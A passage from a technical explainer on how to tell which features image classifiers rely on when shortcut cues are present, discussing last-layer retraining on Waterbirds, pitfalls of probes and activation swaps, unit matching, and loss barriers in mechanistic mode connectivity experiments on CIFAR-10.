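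They conclude that the main problem is the weight the last layer gives to each feature, not a failure to learn the intended feature. This seems right for these datasets but too strong as a general rule. When they retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet network on photographs repainted in random styles, its share of shape-based answers rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the 81% that Geirhos and colleagues reached by training the whole network on such images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it can help the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to shortcuts (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023).

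#### When the stored feature also affects the answer

In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on Waterbirds photographs in which the background always matched the bird type. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but it reached 94% when they replaced every background with plain grey. A network trained on evenly mixed backgrounds did only slightly better on the grey images, at 94.7%. So the first network both represented the bird's features and could use them to classify the images.

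Their analysis suggests why. For networks trained on Waterbirds, the score for each class was close to the sum of a score for the bird alone and a score for the background alone. Suppose the bird contributes 1 or −1 and the background contributes 2 or −2. The background then determines the answer on every photograph with scenery, while the bird determines it on a grey background, which contributes 0.

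Whether this network uses the bird depends on which inputs and outputs we count. On sea and forest backgrounds, changing the bird never changes the final label, but it can change the score. On grey backgrounds, it can change the label too. A comparison of two models should therefore state which inputs and outputs it covers.

#### How probes can mislead

A probe trained to predict the background can succeed by decoding the bird. Bird and background are perfectly correlated in the Waterbirds-CC source photographs, so a probe trained on them will predict their backgrounds perfectly even if the network stores only the bird. On target data with a mix rate of 0.5, its accuracy drops to 50%. The probe's training data must therefore include images in which bird and background conflict, as Kirichenko and colleagues' balanced sets do.

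A powerful probe might also compute the feature on its own from raw input details that the network merely passes along. Running the same probe on an untrained network gives a baseline for this effect.

A simple probe can miss information that is present. Suppose a network stores S XOR N in one unit and N in another. Together they determine the background, S, since flipping the first bit whenever N is 1 recovers it. But a linear probe can't compute XOR, so on target data it can classify at most three of the four equally common combinations correctly, which is 75% accuracy.

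### Changing a feature inside the network

A more direct test changes the stored feature and observes the answer. Suppose a researcher has found a direction v, of length 1, along which the activations represent the background. The researcher runs the network on a gull at sea and records the activations h, then does the same for a photograph of a forest to get h_other. The next step replaces only the part of h that lies along v:

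$$h'=h+\big[(h_{\text{other}}-h)\cdot v\big]\,v$$

The network then computes its answer from h′. If the answer changes, the later layers use whatever v represents. Erasing is similar, but it replaces that part of h with its average over many photographs.

This intervention matches the definition of use more closely than a probe does because it changes one thing, keeps the rest fixed and checks the output. It can also distinguish DivDis heads that use different features. Suppose the shared activations have one unit for the bird and one for the background, with values (1, 1) for a gull at sea and (1, −1) for a gull in a forest. Swapping the background unit's value between the two images changes the answer of a head that uses the background, but not of one that uses the bird.

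Erasing a feature can fail to reveal that a predictor relies on it if the researcher measures only accuracy. The hidden-bit predictor is right on 50% of target photographs, which is no better than guessing, and its accuracy stays at 50% when the background is erased. Comparing its individual answers before and after a background swap shows that it relies on the background.

#### A badly located feature

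The result is only as good as the direction v. Suppose the researcher finds v with a probe trained on Waterbirds-CC source data. The bird and background units always agree there, so the probe may give them equal weight, and v becomes (1, 1)/√2 instead of (0, 1). Swapping the "background" from the gull in the forest into the gull at sea then gives

$$(1,1)+\big[(0,-2)\cdot v\big]\,v=(1,1)-(1,1)=(0,0)$$

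instead of (1, −1). The bird head's score falls from 1 to 0, so it seems to use the background although it doesn't. Finding v on photographs where bird and background vary independently avoids this particular error.

The swap itself is also worth checking. After a correct swap, a separate bird probe should give the same result as before, and a background probe should give the new background. In the example, a bird probe would show that the bird unit had fallen from 1 to 0.

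#### A feature stored twice

A network may store the background in two places. Suppose its score is the value of the first copy plus twice the value of the second, and it answers "waterbird" when the score is positive. For a gull at sea, both copies are 1 and the score is 3. Changing only the first copy to −1 lowers the score to 1, so the answer remains "waterbird". A researcher who knows only about that copy and records only labels would conclude that the network ignores the background. Changing both copies to −1 lowers the score to −3 and reverses the answer.

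Recording scores helps here, but not always. If the network uses whichever copy is larger, changing only one copy leaves the sea photograph's score at 1. But in a forest photograph, where both copies are −1, changing either one to 1 changes the score, so swapping in both directions is worthwhile.

One way to look for copies of the feature is to erase it, train a new probe, and repeat until no probe can find it. But each round may also remove other information, especially if the features are correlated in the probe's training data. At the extreme, replacing all of a layer's activations with those from the other photograph always gives that photograph's answer, so the result can't show which feature mattered.

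Interventions can also create combinations of activations that no photograph produces. If the model's answer changes, this shows what the later layers can respond to, but not necessarily what they respond to on real photographs. Edited images have the same weakness, so an internal swap and a matching edit to the photograph are stronger evidence when they agree than either is alone.

### Matching features across two networks

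Swapping a feature in two networks requires finding it in both. Two networks can perform the same computation with their units in different orders, so unit 5 in one may correspond to unit 80 in the other. A common method pairs the units whose activations are most similar over a set of photographs. This also works for directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent each set of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large collection.

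Like CKA, matching units between networks depends on the photographs used. On Waterbirds-CC source data, a bird unit in one network would perfectly match a background unit in another.

Even a correct match shows only that both networks store the feature, and they may not both use it. To validate a match, a researcher would swap the paired units in each network and check whether both outputs change on the same photographs. This test is necessary even when the units are highly correlated or respond to similar images.

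### Paths between trained networks

A network's parameters can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each parameter. If θ₁ and θ₂ are two trained networks, the straight path between them consists of the networks

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_1+t\,\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

The path has a barrier if the loss somewhere along it is higher than a weighted average of the losses at the two ends.

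In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) asked whether barriers reveal that networks rely on different cues. They call two models mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same changes in the properties that generate the data. A model is invariant to a change if the change doesn't raise its average loss.

This definition is close to comparing which features two models use, but it tests changes to only one property at a time. Lubana and colleagues prove that single changes are enough if the properties vary independently, which they don't when they are completely correlated. Suppose a model takes a majority vote of three cues that always agree on source data. Changing any one cue in a source photograph leaves the model's answer the same, but changing two reverses it.

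The researchers added an artificial cue to existing images. In one experiment, the cue was a small box added to CIFAR-10 photographs, and the box's position depended on the class. They trained some networks on images with the cue and others on images without it. They then tested every network, and points on the paths between them, on images with the cue, without it, with a random cue, and with the right cue on a random photograph.

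Randomising the cue greatly reduced the accuracy of networks that had trained with a reliable cue but did not affect the others. The straight path between the two kinds of network had a loss barrier, even after the researchers matched their units, but a simple curved path did not. So a simple low-loss curve can join networks that rely on different cues. The networks along that curve have low loss on the data used to find it, but they respond differently to changed cues.

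#### What a barrier shows

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must rely on different mechanisms if every straight path between them has a barrier. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and otherwise support it with experiments. The conjecture allows for symmetries, which are different parameter settings that compute the same function.

A barrier can also appear between networks that use the same feature if the test does not adjust for a symmetry in their weights. Suppose a tiny network multiplies the background s by one weight and the result by another. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the score s, so they define identical models. Halfway between them is (0, 0), which gives every photograph a score of 0, so the straight path has a barrier. Lubana and colleagues adjust only for the order of the units and expect other symmetries to matter little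 for networks trained in the usual way.

Two models that use different features may still have no barrier between them. For example, one linear classifier might use only the bird and another only the background. The classifier halfway between them weights both equally and also labels every source photograph correctly. With the usual logarithmic loss, no straight path between linear classifiers has a barrier, whatever features they use. Lubana and colleagues mention linear models as an exception and suggest that mechanisms of similar complexity can be joined by a straight path without a barrier.

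#### Fine-tuning and reliance on the cue

The researchers also tested whether further training on clean images removes reliance on a cue. In the runs below, 60% of the original CIFAR-10 training images had the box, and they then fine-tuned each network on 2,500 images without it. The last column shows accuracy measured against the class that the box indicates, so high accuracy means the network follows the box.

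| Method | No box | Right box | Random box | Right box, random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks did well on clean images, but their predictions still followed the box whenever it was present. In related runs with small or medium learning rates, there was still no barrier on the straight path between the network and its earlier version, and both responded to the box in similar ways.

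Last-layer retraining did much worse here than in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, probably because the retraining images were different. Those experiments used balanced sets that include photographs in which the shortcut conflicts with the label, so a last layer that relies on the shortcut makes errors. The clean images used here contain no box, so a last layer can fit them and still keep a large weight on the box.

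Lubana and colleagues' own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two terms to the loss. One creates a barrier between the new network and the old one, and the other makes the average representation of each class similar with and without the cue. The second term directly discourages reliance on the cue, so the good result isn't clear evidence that creating a barrier changes the features, although they report that both terms were important. The method worked less well on CIFAR-100. When 90% of the original training images there had the cue, the network still predicted the class indicated by the cue for 46% of random photographs.

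All these experiments use artificial cues that networks learn easily and researchers can remove exactly. Lubana and colleagues leave natural images to future work. They had to test each network on images with changed cues to check what a barrier meant, and anyone who can make such images can compare the networks' features directly.
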